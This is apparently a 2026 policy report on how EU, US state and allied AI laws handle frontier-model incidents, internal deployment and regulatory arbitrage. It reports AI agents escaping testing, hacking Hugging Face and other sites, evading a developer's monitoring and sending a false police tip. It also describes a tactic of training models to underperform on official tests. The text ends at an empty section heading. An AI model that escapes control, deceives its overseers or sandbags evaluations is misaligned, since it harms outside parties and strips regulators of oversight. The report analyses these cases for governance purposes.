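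- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that an unknown party had hacked its servers, as Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* records. It knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it.
- 21 July: OpenAI said publicly that the models were its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It also reported the incident to the AI Office. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".
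- Late July: Two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of models that cost $100 million or more to train to be able to slow them down or shut them off. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. On 31 July senior Commission officials responded that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).
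- August: The Commission used its new powers for the first time, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported, by demanding information on security, safety and copyright from leading developers. MLex puts the number of companies at more than 30.
- 5 September: OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the German wiki, which outside researchers had discovered. Reuters had found that OpenAI's leadership knew about it weeks earlier.
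- 11 September: Independent security researchers published their findings on RubyGems. OpenAI replied that its agents had done harmless tasks there and fetched public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.
- September: The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach in June. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).
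- 9 October: The Commission convened its scientific panel to discuss models that escape control. On the same day Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that US government agencies run. In one case from July, a Claude model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police, who called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".
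- 14 October: Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating both companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that both had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.
- 16 November: California sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported.
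- 4 December: Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin in December or slip to January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission said only that it was still assessing their replies.

Hugging Face discovered its own break-in, and outside researchers found what had happened on the wiki and at RubyGems. No regulator discovered any of these incidents. Regulators depended on the developer to tell them, and the developer either didn't know or was slow to tell them.

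Australia's case is the clearest example of a safety gap. No frontier AI law entitled its government to a report. Under the EU's Code, the breach might have counted as a serious cyberattack, but the report would have gone to Brussels, where nobody would have had to pass it on to Australia. A reporting deadline would have started only when OpenAI discovered the breach, so it would not necessarily have helped in June, but it would have helped if OpenAI knew well before September.

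### Which of these incidents were reportable?

The Hugging Face break-in was a cyberattack, and the EU's Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting those. It also involved two of the systemic risks that the Commission's guidance names, loss of control and offensive hacking. If the AI Act covered the models, the incident was reportable.

California law probably didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The state could still argue that the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring, but it would also have to show that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The state's lawsuit is about OpenAI's safeguards before the attack, not a late report. Such a lawsuit can punish a company and perhaps deter others, but this one came four months after the break-in.

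The wiki is harder to classify because the agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The Next Web points out that a model behaving in ways nobody intended, without concrete consequences, has no obvious reporting deadline in the EU. Yet a regulator would surely want to know about agents that organise themselves on somebody else's website for two months, because the next group might cause harm.

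It isn't clear whether OpenAI reported the wiki. The Next Web, relying on Reuters, wrote in September that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that OpenAI filed a report. Euractiv wrote on 18 September, in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, that OpenAI had not filed one. Both outlets seem to rely on the same round of Commission statements, so one of them may have misunderstood which incident the spokesperson meant.

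The spokesperson was clearer about RubyGems, saying that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, because the only incident it is known to have reported was also the worst. That is a reasonable guess, though the Act does not say exactly how serious an incident has to be. That same week, OpenAI published its own framework for faster reporting.

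### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still under test?

The Hugging Face case raised a more basic question, because OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released. Several provisions of the Act are relevant to this, and they are hard to reconcile.

Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to companies that place an AI model or an AI system on the EU market. A system is a model together with the software and tools that allow it to do things. The Act also applies to companies that put a system "into service", which includes supplying it for their own use in the EU. Article 2(1) has no equivalent phrase about own use for models. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and companies elsewhere if people in the EU use their system's output.

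Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

On a simple reading, a company that keeps a model to itself never places it on the market, so the duties for general-purpose models never begin. Anselm Küsters takes roughly this view of the break-in in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. Article 2(8) exempted the test because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. The duty to report serious incidents applies to developers whose models are on the market, so Küsters concludes that the incident "likely falls outside" the reporting rules. Küsters also sees the gap as structural, because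 developers carry out their most demanding tests before release, and compares aviation, where independent investigators look into accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones.

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) argues for broader coverage. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote before the incidents. His subject is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without releasing it. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Pistillo worries most about AI research, in which a company's best model helps to design and train the next one.

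He first argues that the Act covers AI systems used only inside a company. The Act's definition of an AI system doesn't distinguish between users inside and outside a company, and putting a system into service includes supplying it for "own use in the Union". The Act therefore covers an internal coding agent that a developer gives its staff in Dublin.

Pistillo then has to extend his argument from systems to models, because the strictest duties apply to models. Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, treats a model as on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. He adds that frontier developers nearly always do this, because a model can't do much by itself. To automate research, it needs access to computing, code and other tools. So nearly all the internal models that matter most would be covered.

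Pistillo argues that the exemption for scientific research doesn't cover the developer, because it applies only to models developed "specifically" for the "sole" purpose of such research. A model that a company built for many purposes doesn't qualify just because researchers use it. Recital 25 also separates scientific research from research aimed at products. To distinguish the two, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance per year. The AI equivalent might be a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it. Work on making the company's chips run more efficiently would be product research. He concedes that scale is an awkward test, since the Large Hadron Collider is large but clearly scientific.

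Finally, he reads Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external, so its coverage ends when staff begin to use the system.

Pistillo also argues that, under the narrower reading, the Act would oddly cover a company's weaker internal systems but leave out the general-purpose models that could do the most damage.

Pistillo's argument is careful, and he calls the question open, but it faces serious objections. Recital 97 also says that the duties for models should not apply when a developer uses its own model "for purely internal processes", provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer would cite that sentence first. Another objection is that recitals can help to interpret a law but cannot override its articles, a rule Pistillo himself relies on when he rejects a broad reading of a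 different recital. He also acknowledges that nobody knows how the courts will interpret "in the Union". If a company lets only its staff in San Francisco use a model, and nothing the model produces reaches Europe, his argument has little to support it.

His argument also has limited use in the Hugging Face case, because he separates internal deployment from the testing before it, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Even if he is right, the unreleased model might have been exempt until it escaped.

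The newest part of the dispute is about what happens at that point. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover real-world testing, which gives him some support, although its drafters were presumably thinking of tests that developers run there on purpose.

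A more modest argument for coverage is that one of the models was already on sale. International Security Journal's *OpenAI and Hugging Face detail AI-driven security incident* reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. DIGITAL SME, which represents smaller technology companies, notes that Sol was available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to secure it and to report serious incidents involving it. The objection about unreleased models doesn't apply to Sol, a point Küsters's analysis misses because it treats the model as simply unreleased.

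Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, similarly concludes that the break-in was reportable but that future ones may not be. This seems the best reading of current law, but it is uncomfortable because the EU's right to be told about an escape would depend on whether a released model happened to be involved.

The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing the model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped to negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty" and that the Act would need an update if the exemption turned out to be broad. Stanciuc reports that the Commission might instead treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 would support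 this approach, because the duty to assess and reduce a model's risks covers the model's whole life, including development before release. But the approach works only if the Act covers the model.

California avoided most of this argument by writing internal use into the law. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their frontier models. They must also send the state's emergency agency a summary of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months. Both duties apply even if the developer never sells the model.

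California's law clearly covers an unreleased model above its threshold but not a break-in that injures nobody, while the EU's clearly covers a serious break-in but perhaps not an unreleased model. If the models that attacked Hugging Face had all been unreleased, OpenAI might not have had to report the attack in either place. Either jurisdiction could close that gap on its own by adopting a few words from the other's law.

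### Who gets to examine a model before release?

Authorities would depend less on incident reports if they could examine a dangerous model early, but the EU's experience with Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, was discouraging.

In early May the director of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament that her office had held talks with Anthropic but still had no access to its Mythos model. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, also reports that Anthropic had declined to meet parliamentarians and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model that month. Agence Europe reports that Anthropic did offer ENISA access to Mythos. But according to The Next Web, the AI Office and its outside evaluators were still struggling at the end of July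 to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos.

Britain had no such trouble, at least with the first version. In April, AISI had Mythos Preview attack one of its simulated company networks, according to the institute's December report on newer models. For that report, it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards switched off, which requires substantial cooperation from the developer.

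The government with no frontier law got access first, partly because the EU's powers to demand access did not begin until August. AISI also had its own test networks and years of practice. A company may prefer to show a dangerous model to an institute that can't fine it, though this is a guess. If it's right, giving AISI the power to impose penalties could reduce the goodwill it now relies on.

In May a Commission spokesperson promised that, once the August powers began, the EU would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it. The Commission has also promised a blueprint for structured access to frontier models. A developer could still argue that the Act does not cover unreleased models, and that the AI Office therefore has no right to evaluate them.

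## How could a developer exploit the differences?

Regulatory arbitrage costs money, so a difference between two laws doesn't tempt every developer. Moving staff or servers abroad is expensive, a developer may lose its customers in the stricter country, and a regulator may decide that the arrangement was illegal after all. Arbitrage pays if:

compliance cost saved + value of time saved > cost of moving or restructuring + profit lost with the market + expected penalty

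The expected penalty is the size of the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it.

### When arbitrage pays

Suppose one ally requires 30 days of safety testing before release and the others require none. Two developers would normally finish the tests and then release their models everywhere on the same day. Both consider leaving the strict country's market for a year to avoid the tests. There is a 5% chance that the regulator fines them anyway, because a reseller has brought the model into the country. The figures are invented.

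| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost saved | $20 million | $5 million |
| Value of releasing 30 days earlier elsewhere | 30 × $5 million = $150 million | 30 × $0.1 million = $3 million |
| Cost of restructuring | $30 million | $1 million |
| Profit lost in the strict country | $800 million | $3 million |
| Expected penalty | 5% of $600 million = $30 million | 5% of $20 million = $1 million |
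| Result of leaving | Loses $690 million | Gains $3 million |

The large developer stays because it has too many customers to lose. The small one leaves because it has few.

But the large developer would do better to release the model immediately in every other country, do the tests, and enter the strict market a month later. It still pays the $20 million for compliance, but it loses no customers, since it would have made them wait 30 days anyway. It gains $150 million from the earlier release elsewhere and spends perhaps $2 million on a separate launch.

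A small difference in rules can therefore matter a lot. If the tests took only two days, releasing early elsewhere would still bring in $10 million for the same $2 million. If a rival were about to launch a better model and each day were worth $50 million, one day would be worth more than twice the developer's compliance budget.

Penalties can look small compared with what a developer earns by releasing earlier. New York's lawmakers cut the maximum for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). If the chance of the maximum fine were 50%, the cut would have reduced the expected penalty from $5 million to $500,000. Our large developer would earn back $500,000 by releasing about two and a half hours earlier.

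Compliance costs are hard to estimate. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add as much as 17% to development costs. For a developer that spends $500 million on a model, €400,000 is trivial, while 17% would be $85 million. Both estimates are for AI projects in general, so the cost for a frontier model could be quite different.

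### Avoiding a law without breaking it

Yew and colleagues study "avoision", which is conduct on the line between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. They include a tactic only if it complies with the letter of the AI Act, defeats the Act's purpose and saves the company money. They sort the tactics into three groups: staying out of the Act's scope, fitting one of its exemptions, and qualifying for a category with lighter requirements.

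A company that stays out of scope escapes the whole EU AI Act. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to nuclear radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which produced seeds with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. An AI company might similarly run its model outside the EU, where a person would read the output and send a decision to European customers. The company would then argue that the customers were using a human's decision and not an AI system's output.

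Arguments like this can fail. Google once argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to what it did on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because people had taken the photographs in Illinois and uploaded them from there.

Yew and colleagues cite Japan as an example of fitting an exemption, because it killed about 330 whales a year under an exception for scientific research in the international whaling rules. The AI Act also exempts scientific research, so a company might label commercial work as research until it was ready to sell the result. Courts may reject this tactic too. In several American patent cases, defendants claimed a research exemption for activities that brought in revenue, and lost.

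In 2001, Chrysler designed a small vehicle to fit a lighter regulatory category. The distance between its wheels made it a "light truck" under US environmental rules, which were easier on trucks than on cars. Imported trucks were subject to an extra tax, so Chrysler imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then tore out the rear seats and seatbelts, which turned them back into trucks. This is the closest of the three examples to arbitrage between allies, because Chrysler exploited a difference in how two sets of rules defined the same object.

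For an AI developer, the lighter category is models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. A developer could stay below this threshold by distilling a small model from a large one, or by spreading the training over so many devices that nobody can measure the total. Yew and colleagues also suggest that a developer could train its model to do badly on official tests, and compare this to the devices Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests. The comparison suggests that the tactic may be unlawful. In California, at least, rigged results would probably break the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

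Yew and colleagues found little documentation of anyone avoiding the AI Act in these ways, so they relied on historical cases. They published in June 2025, before the duties for general-purpose models began, and warn that courts may rule out some of the tactics. A few famous cases show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is or whether frontier developers will copy it.

### Keeping the best model inside the company

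The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply when a developer places a model on the EU market, while California also regulates large developers' internal use. A developer could keep its best model for its own staff and sell Europeans a weaker one.

A developer could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations for its researchers, then distil a small model from it using 5 × 10^24 and sell only the small one. The small model is below the EU's threshold because the European Commission doesn't count the computing used to train the parent model. New York's original law would have covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but Cooley notes that lawmakers deleted this clause.

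The Commission can respond by designating the small model as posing systemic risk, if it is capable enough. It can also treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, so the Act would cover the large model if the company used it to run its European customer service. Whether the Act covers a model that only helps with the company's research is disputed.

The California Legislature lets a large developer provide summaries of risks from internal use on "another reasonable schedule" instead of every three months. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it "deploys" a model, which excludes giving the model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it. This exclusion helps independent testers, but it could also cover a long private trial with selected companies.

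A developer could also exploit limits on where the laws apply. New York's law covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. SB 53 has no express territorial limit, but California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply elsewhere, according to Cooley. A company that trained a model in Texas and used it only there might avoid both laws as well as the EU's. If no other law applied, this would be a safety gap, because a model can escape or be stolen even if it is never put on sale.

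### Releasing first where no review applies

A developer that eventually wants European customers could sell first in Britain, Japan, Canada or Australia while it prepares for the EU. None of those countries legally requires developers to assess a frontier model's risks.

How much this reduces safety depends on the model. A Californian developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish its transparency report by the time of deployment anyway, so it would gain little by starting in London. The developer of a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would have no binding frontier duties in those first markets. Until the model reached the EU, there would be a safety gap that also affected people outside those markets. For example, somebody in London could use the model to attack a hospital in Berlin before the developer had any duties in the EU.

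Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Canadian company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France. Under the Commission's rule for models that reach the EU indirectly, the model counts as on the EU market and the American developer is responsible for it. The developer can avoid this responsibility by excluding the model's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the Canadian company becomes the provider.

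A contract clause can therefore move the duties from the company that trained the model to one that may know little about it. The Commission could still fine the Canadian company, but that company might be unable to explain how the model was trained or to fix a dangerous fault in it.

Developers can also exploit compliance deadlines. The EU gave them until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Commission doesn't treat later training as creating a new model, so a developer might claim the 2027 deadline for a much improved version of an old one. It is unclear how much a developer could improve a model and still qualify, and the opportunity ends when the deadline passes.

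### Dividing training and sales between companies

The EU regulates the company that places a model on the market under its own name, while the American states regulate the company that trains it. A corporate group might therefore train a model through one subsidiary and sell it through another.

A developer would mostly fail to escape the rules by moving development to a subsidiary or another company. The European Commission treats a company as the provider if it sells a model that somebody else developed on its behalf. California counts the revenue of all affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or are under the same control. A subsidiary with no revenue would still be a large frontier developer if its parent earned $20 billion.

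But the affiliate rule depends on control. Suppose a large technology company pays an independent start-up to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then sells the model under its own brand. The start-up is a frontier developer, but it doesn't need a safety framework if its revenue, including those payments, stays below $500 million. The state laws may not cover the larger company, despite its revenue, because it didn't train the model.

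If the giant also sells the model in the EU, it must meet the full EU duties, and the arrangement saves it only some American paperwork. If it sells only in the United States, neither company has to write a safety framework, though the start-up must still report critical safety incidents to the authorities.

### Modifying another company's model

The EU's one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model is only a rough test of whether the company has significantly changed the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The European Commission expects such changes only in exceptional cases.

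If a company's changes to a systemic-risk model cross the threshold, it must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for its version. Its technical documentation only needs to cover what it changed.

The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same extra data takes more computing for a larger model, and it wanted to treat large and small models equally. As a result, the limit is high for the largest models. If the original model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, another company could use almost 10^26 to modify it without becoming a provider. That is nearly ten times the amount that puts a new model under the strictest EU duties.

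A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it has a much lower limit. For a systemic-risk model, the limit is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. In this example, learning the true figure would raise the company's limit thirtyfold.

The guidelines also have no rule for several companies that modify a model one after another. Five companies could each add 30% of the original training compute, and the final version would have used two and a half times as much compute as the original. This would not work if the companies acted on the original developer's behalf, because the Commission counts such work as the developer's own.

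The American states can be stricter than the EU on modified models, because they count the compute used for the original training as well as for the modification. A company that adds 2 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 probably becomes a frontier developer in California, although it used less than a quarter of the original compute and would not be a provider in the EU.

Most modifications are harmless, and exempting a small firm from the systemic-risk duties when it adapts a model for its accountants saves money without reducing safety. But a modification that takes little compute could also make a model dangerous. A company might remove a model's safeguards with a thousandth of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold. The Commission could still argue that this significantly changed the systemic risk, because the threshold is only indicative and the guidelines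 are not binding. If it applied the threshold strictly, no company would be responsible for the modified version as its provider. The EU could close that safety gap without its allies' help.

### Publishing the weights

A developer can also publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. If it does so in a country with no binding rules, people in every other country can have a copy the same day.

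The Commission treats uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the EU market if people in the EU can download it. The developer is the provider even if another company runs the repository. The developer could try to exclude Europeans in the licence, but it would then lose any open-source exemption, because the Commission requires a free licence to let everyone use the model. Systemic-risk models don't qualify for that exemption anyway, so their developers would not lose it by excluding Europeans.

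In the other cases a company usually controls the model, so a regulator can pressure it. But once thousands of people have copied the weights, the developer can't recall them. The Commission could fine the developer if it had assets in Europe, but the copies would remain in use. This is the clearest safety gap of the five, because an authority with full legal powers might still be unable to act.

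Better coordination between allies would only partly help. Allies could agree on what a developer must test before publishing a model's weights, but they could not bind developers in China.

### The trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation

Governments could respond to these tactics by extending their laws further abroad, but Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue that companies may then leave the market. They describe AI regulation as a game in which a government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or increase enforcement, for example by applying its law to foreign conduct that has effects at home. Companies can then leave, as Google and Meta did when they pulled out of China instead of complying with its censorship laws.

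When several governments regulate the same companies, they face a tradeoff between arbitrage and fragmentation. If they tolerate each other's different rules, companies can exploit the differences. If each government enforces its own rules abroad, companies have fewer loopholes but may have to build a separate product for each market or abandon some markets.

Both problems could be reduced if governments harmonised their rules, or if companies followed one powerful jurisdiction's rules everywhere, as Apple did when it adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after an EU mandate. Lancieri and colleagues thought both outcomes unlikely for AI in the near future, because governments connect it so closely with security and industrial policy. They instead expected selective cooperation, particularly among US allies, in what the full article, *AI regulation* (2025), calls "clubs" of countries with similar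 interests.

The argument describes the choice persuasively, but it doesn't measure the downsides of either option, so allies can't use it to decide how much divergence to accept. It also seems to fit some loopholes better than others. California's affiliate rule stops a corporate group from using a small subsidiary to avoid the law, without requiring any company to build a special model for California. A British power to inspect companies anywhere in the world is more likely to cause the conflicts that Lancieri and colleagues have in mind.

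They also warn that companies could persuade governments to harmonise around weak rules. Even a shared law leaves room for arbitrage if officials apply it differently. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, sees this risk in the EU's regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a national regulator's supervision before selling them. If member states run their sandboxes differently, companies may choose the most convenient one. The sandboxes are mainly for high-risk products such as software that filters job applicants, but allies with a common frontier AI law would have the same problem if each interpreted it differently.

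## Have the differences changed where developers release their models?

Developers have sometimes sold a model in the United States before selling it in Europe, or never sold it in Europe at all. The usual reason was privacy law, rather than the profit a large developer could in theory make by staggering its releases. The most dramatic interruption of 2026 came from a US export-control order, which led Anthropic to switch off two models for users everywhere, including in allied countries.

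### GovAI's count of 375 releases

The fullest evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. The study covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares access in the EU and the UK with access in the US.

| | EU | UK |
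|---|---|---|
| Releases that came later than in the US, or never came | 11% | 7% |
| The same figure for Meta alone | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delays to the highest-ranked model of the time | 71 days for the web app of Claude 3 Opus | None |

These percentages come to roughly 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK, so the study's total of 68 cases seems to count a release twice if it was delayed in both.

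The delay to Claude 3 Opus in Europe in the spring of 2024 affected only the web app. From the first day, European programmers could use the model through its API, which lets software companies build it into their own products.

Delays also became rarer over time. GovAI suggests that this was because the companies had grown more commercial, with proper compliance departments and stronger reasons to sell widely, or because regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models. In the first five months of 2026, every model that these companies released to the public reached the EU and the UK on time. They gave some models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations.

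The researchers looked for public sources on each delay and judged its most likely cause. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The remaining three presumably had no clear main cause.

Data protection law was the largest regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more trouble than text-only models.

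Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays. GovAI attributes this to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to say how it applied to language models. If this is right, developers could treat allies' markets differently even if the allies adopted nearly identical frontier AI laws.

### What the count cannot show

Public sources are unreliable evidence of a company's motives. A company whose product is late would usually rather blame a regulator than its own engineers, and regulators have an incentive to blame the company.

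Apple's AI version of Siri, for example, has been delayed in Europe. In June 2026 Apple said that EU regulators had rejected every proposal it made for bringing the assistant to iPhones and iPads under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. Apple gave no date for a European release, as Stan (2026) reports in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. The EU held Apple responsible, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). To assign the delay one main cause, a researcher would have to decide which side to believe.

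GovAI's four companies don't include Apple, xAI, Mistral or any small start-up, although a small developer with few European customers has the least to lose by staying out of the European market.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented any release. That finding is weaker than it may seem, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The researchers themselves urged caution about the result, as Figueiredo (2026) notes in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. (The GDPR is the EU's data protection law.)

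John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Markeviciute that policymakers should take delays into account when they design AI rules (*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). This is sensible, but a frontier safety law has different requirements from a privacy law, so we can't use the 11% figure to predict how many delays the safety law would cause.

There is little evidence from after August. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA waited three months for Mythos 5, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports. OpenAI evidently wasn't trying to keep its new model away from European officials. But an agency's access doesn't show when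 ordinary customers got a model. To find out whether enforcement has changed anything, somebody would have to repeat GovAI's count for releases since 2 August 2026.

Even complete release data would miss the models that developers keep for internal use, so it wouldn't show whether a developer had kept its best model in-house to avoid the AI Act. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume such models are outside EU law.

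### Why a delay is not a safety gap

The delay in releasing the Claude 3 Opus web app in Europe kept a useful product from Europeans, but it did not cause any risk to go unregulated. An earlier release would not have brought the model under the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, because those duties did not yet exist.

A delay can make people in the waiting country safer if users elsewhere discover a fault and the developer fixes it before releasing the model there. But if the model is good at finding security flaws, a delay can also make them less safe, because their hospitals and banks can't use it to repair their systems, while attackers may have other tools.

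A safety gap exists when no authority can deal with the risk. A developer can create one by releasing a dangerous model first in a country without binding rules. The same gap would exist if the developer never planned to sell in Europe, and GovAI would then count the model as withheld. GovAI's percentages therefore measure access to products, not how often no authority's rules covered a dangerous model.

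Punctual releases in Europe do not show that one rule suits every country, either. The AI Act does not require official approval before release, so a company can release a model everywhere on the same day and argue with the Commission afterwards. It has little to gain by making Europeans wait. A company that releases on time may have met the EU's duties easily, or it may have neglected them because it expects no penalty.

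### Does the strictest market set the rule for everyone?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread around the world without a treaty. Companies may follow an EU rule everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, or other governments may copy the rule into their own laws.

Suppose the EU requires a safety test that costs $20 million. A developer that wants European customers has to pay for the test. It would save nothing by selling Americans an untested version, so Americans get the tested model too.

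Bradford's argument depends on five conditions, and frontier AI meets some of them better than others:

- The market must be large. The EU has about 450 million people, and few big developers would want to give them up.
- Regulators must be able to enforce the rule. The Commission can impose large fines but has few specialists.
- The rule must be stricter than other countries' rules. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, and its list of risks is longer.
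- Companies must be unable to escape by moving. A law about models on sale in Europe follows the customers, so moving the servers to Texas doesn't help. This condition fails for a model that never leaves the company.
- The product must be hard to divide. If a developer can cheaply make a separate version for each market, only Europeans get the benefit of the European rule.

The last condition is the most doubtful. GovAI's cases show that developers can treat markets differently, since they repeatedly sold a model in the United States while delaying its release in Europe. They can also vary the safeguards on a single model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable has much stronger protections against misuse. A developer could likewise apply stronger filters for users in Paris than for users in Dallas. Training a separate model for each market would be far more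 expensive, so a rule that affects training is more likely to benefit everyone.

New York's law is a poor example of the Brussels effect. When lawmakers rewrote the text, they moved it towards California's law, which is milder than the EU's. They can't have chosen California's law for its strictness, but they may have chosen it because California has a larger economy than New York and is home to most of the developers.

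American proposals can be stricter than European ones. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. No later bill in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan revived the shutdown requirement.

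Companies' own safety frameworks seem to offer better evidence for the effect. CSIS cites a 2025 report by Oxford University researchers that compared several of these frameworks with the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice and found that they largely matched. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Code was finished, so its drafters may have borrowed from the companies.

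CSIS doubts that the EU exported its regulatory model. It points out that the first influential document was American, President Biden's 2023 executive order. Most state bills still use the order's computing threshold, and the EU's negotiators treated it as a benchmark. After that, by CSIS's account, the same people helped shape all the laws. Besides Bengio, they included Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the frontier AI report commissioned by California's governor and was vice-chair of the group that wrote the Code's transparency chapter. State lawmakers coordinated their bills, and some of the campaign groups active on both sides of the Atlantic shared funders.

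This is the more convincing account of why the laws look alike, but CSIS does not measure how much influence each participant had, and it accepts that European policy may have had some. Its explanation is mainly about the texts of laws, so it leaves open whether developers give customers elsewhere the protections that only the EU requires. Better evidence that they do would be a developer assessing large-scale manipulation before releasing a model only in the United States, where none of the three state laws requires it.

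### Which duties travel with the model?

Some duties change the model itself, which also benefits customers abroad who use the same version. Other duties create a relationship between a company and one government, and foreign governments can't use that relationship.

| Duty under one country's law | Does it protect people in other countries? |
|---|---|
| Testing a model and training it to refuse dangerous requests | Yes, if the developer sells the same version there |
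| Protecting the weights from theft | Yes, because a thief could use them anywhere |
| Publishing a safety framework | Partly: anyone can read it, but foreign officials can't enforce it |
| Filtering users' requests and the model's answers | Only where the developer switches the filters on |
| Reporting incidents | Only if the authority that receives the report passes it on |
| Giving officials access to a model | Only if those officials share what they find |
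| Obeying an order to withdraw a model | Only if the developer also withdraws it abroad |

The duties in the first two rows need the least harmonisation, at least for a developer that sells in the strict market. Those in the last three rows matter most in an emergency, and a country that relies on another's law can't count on any of them.

### The June 2026 export-control order

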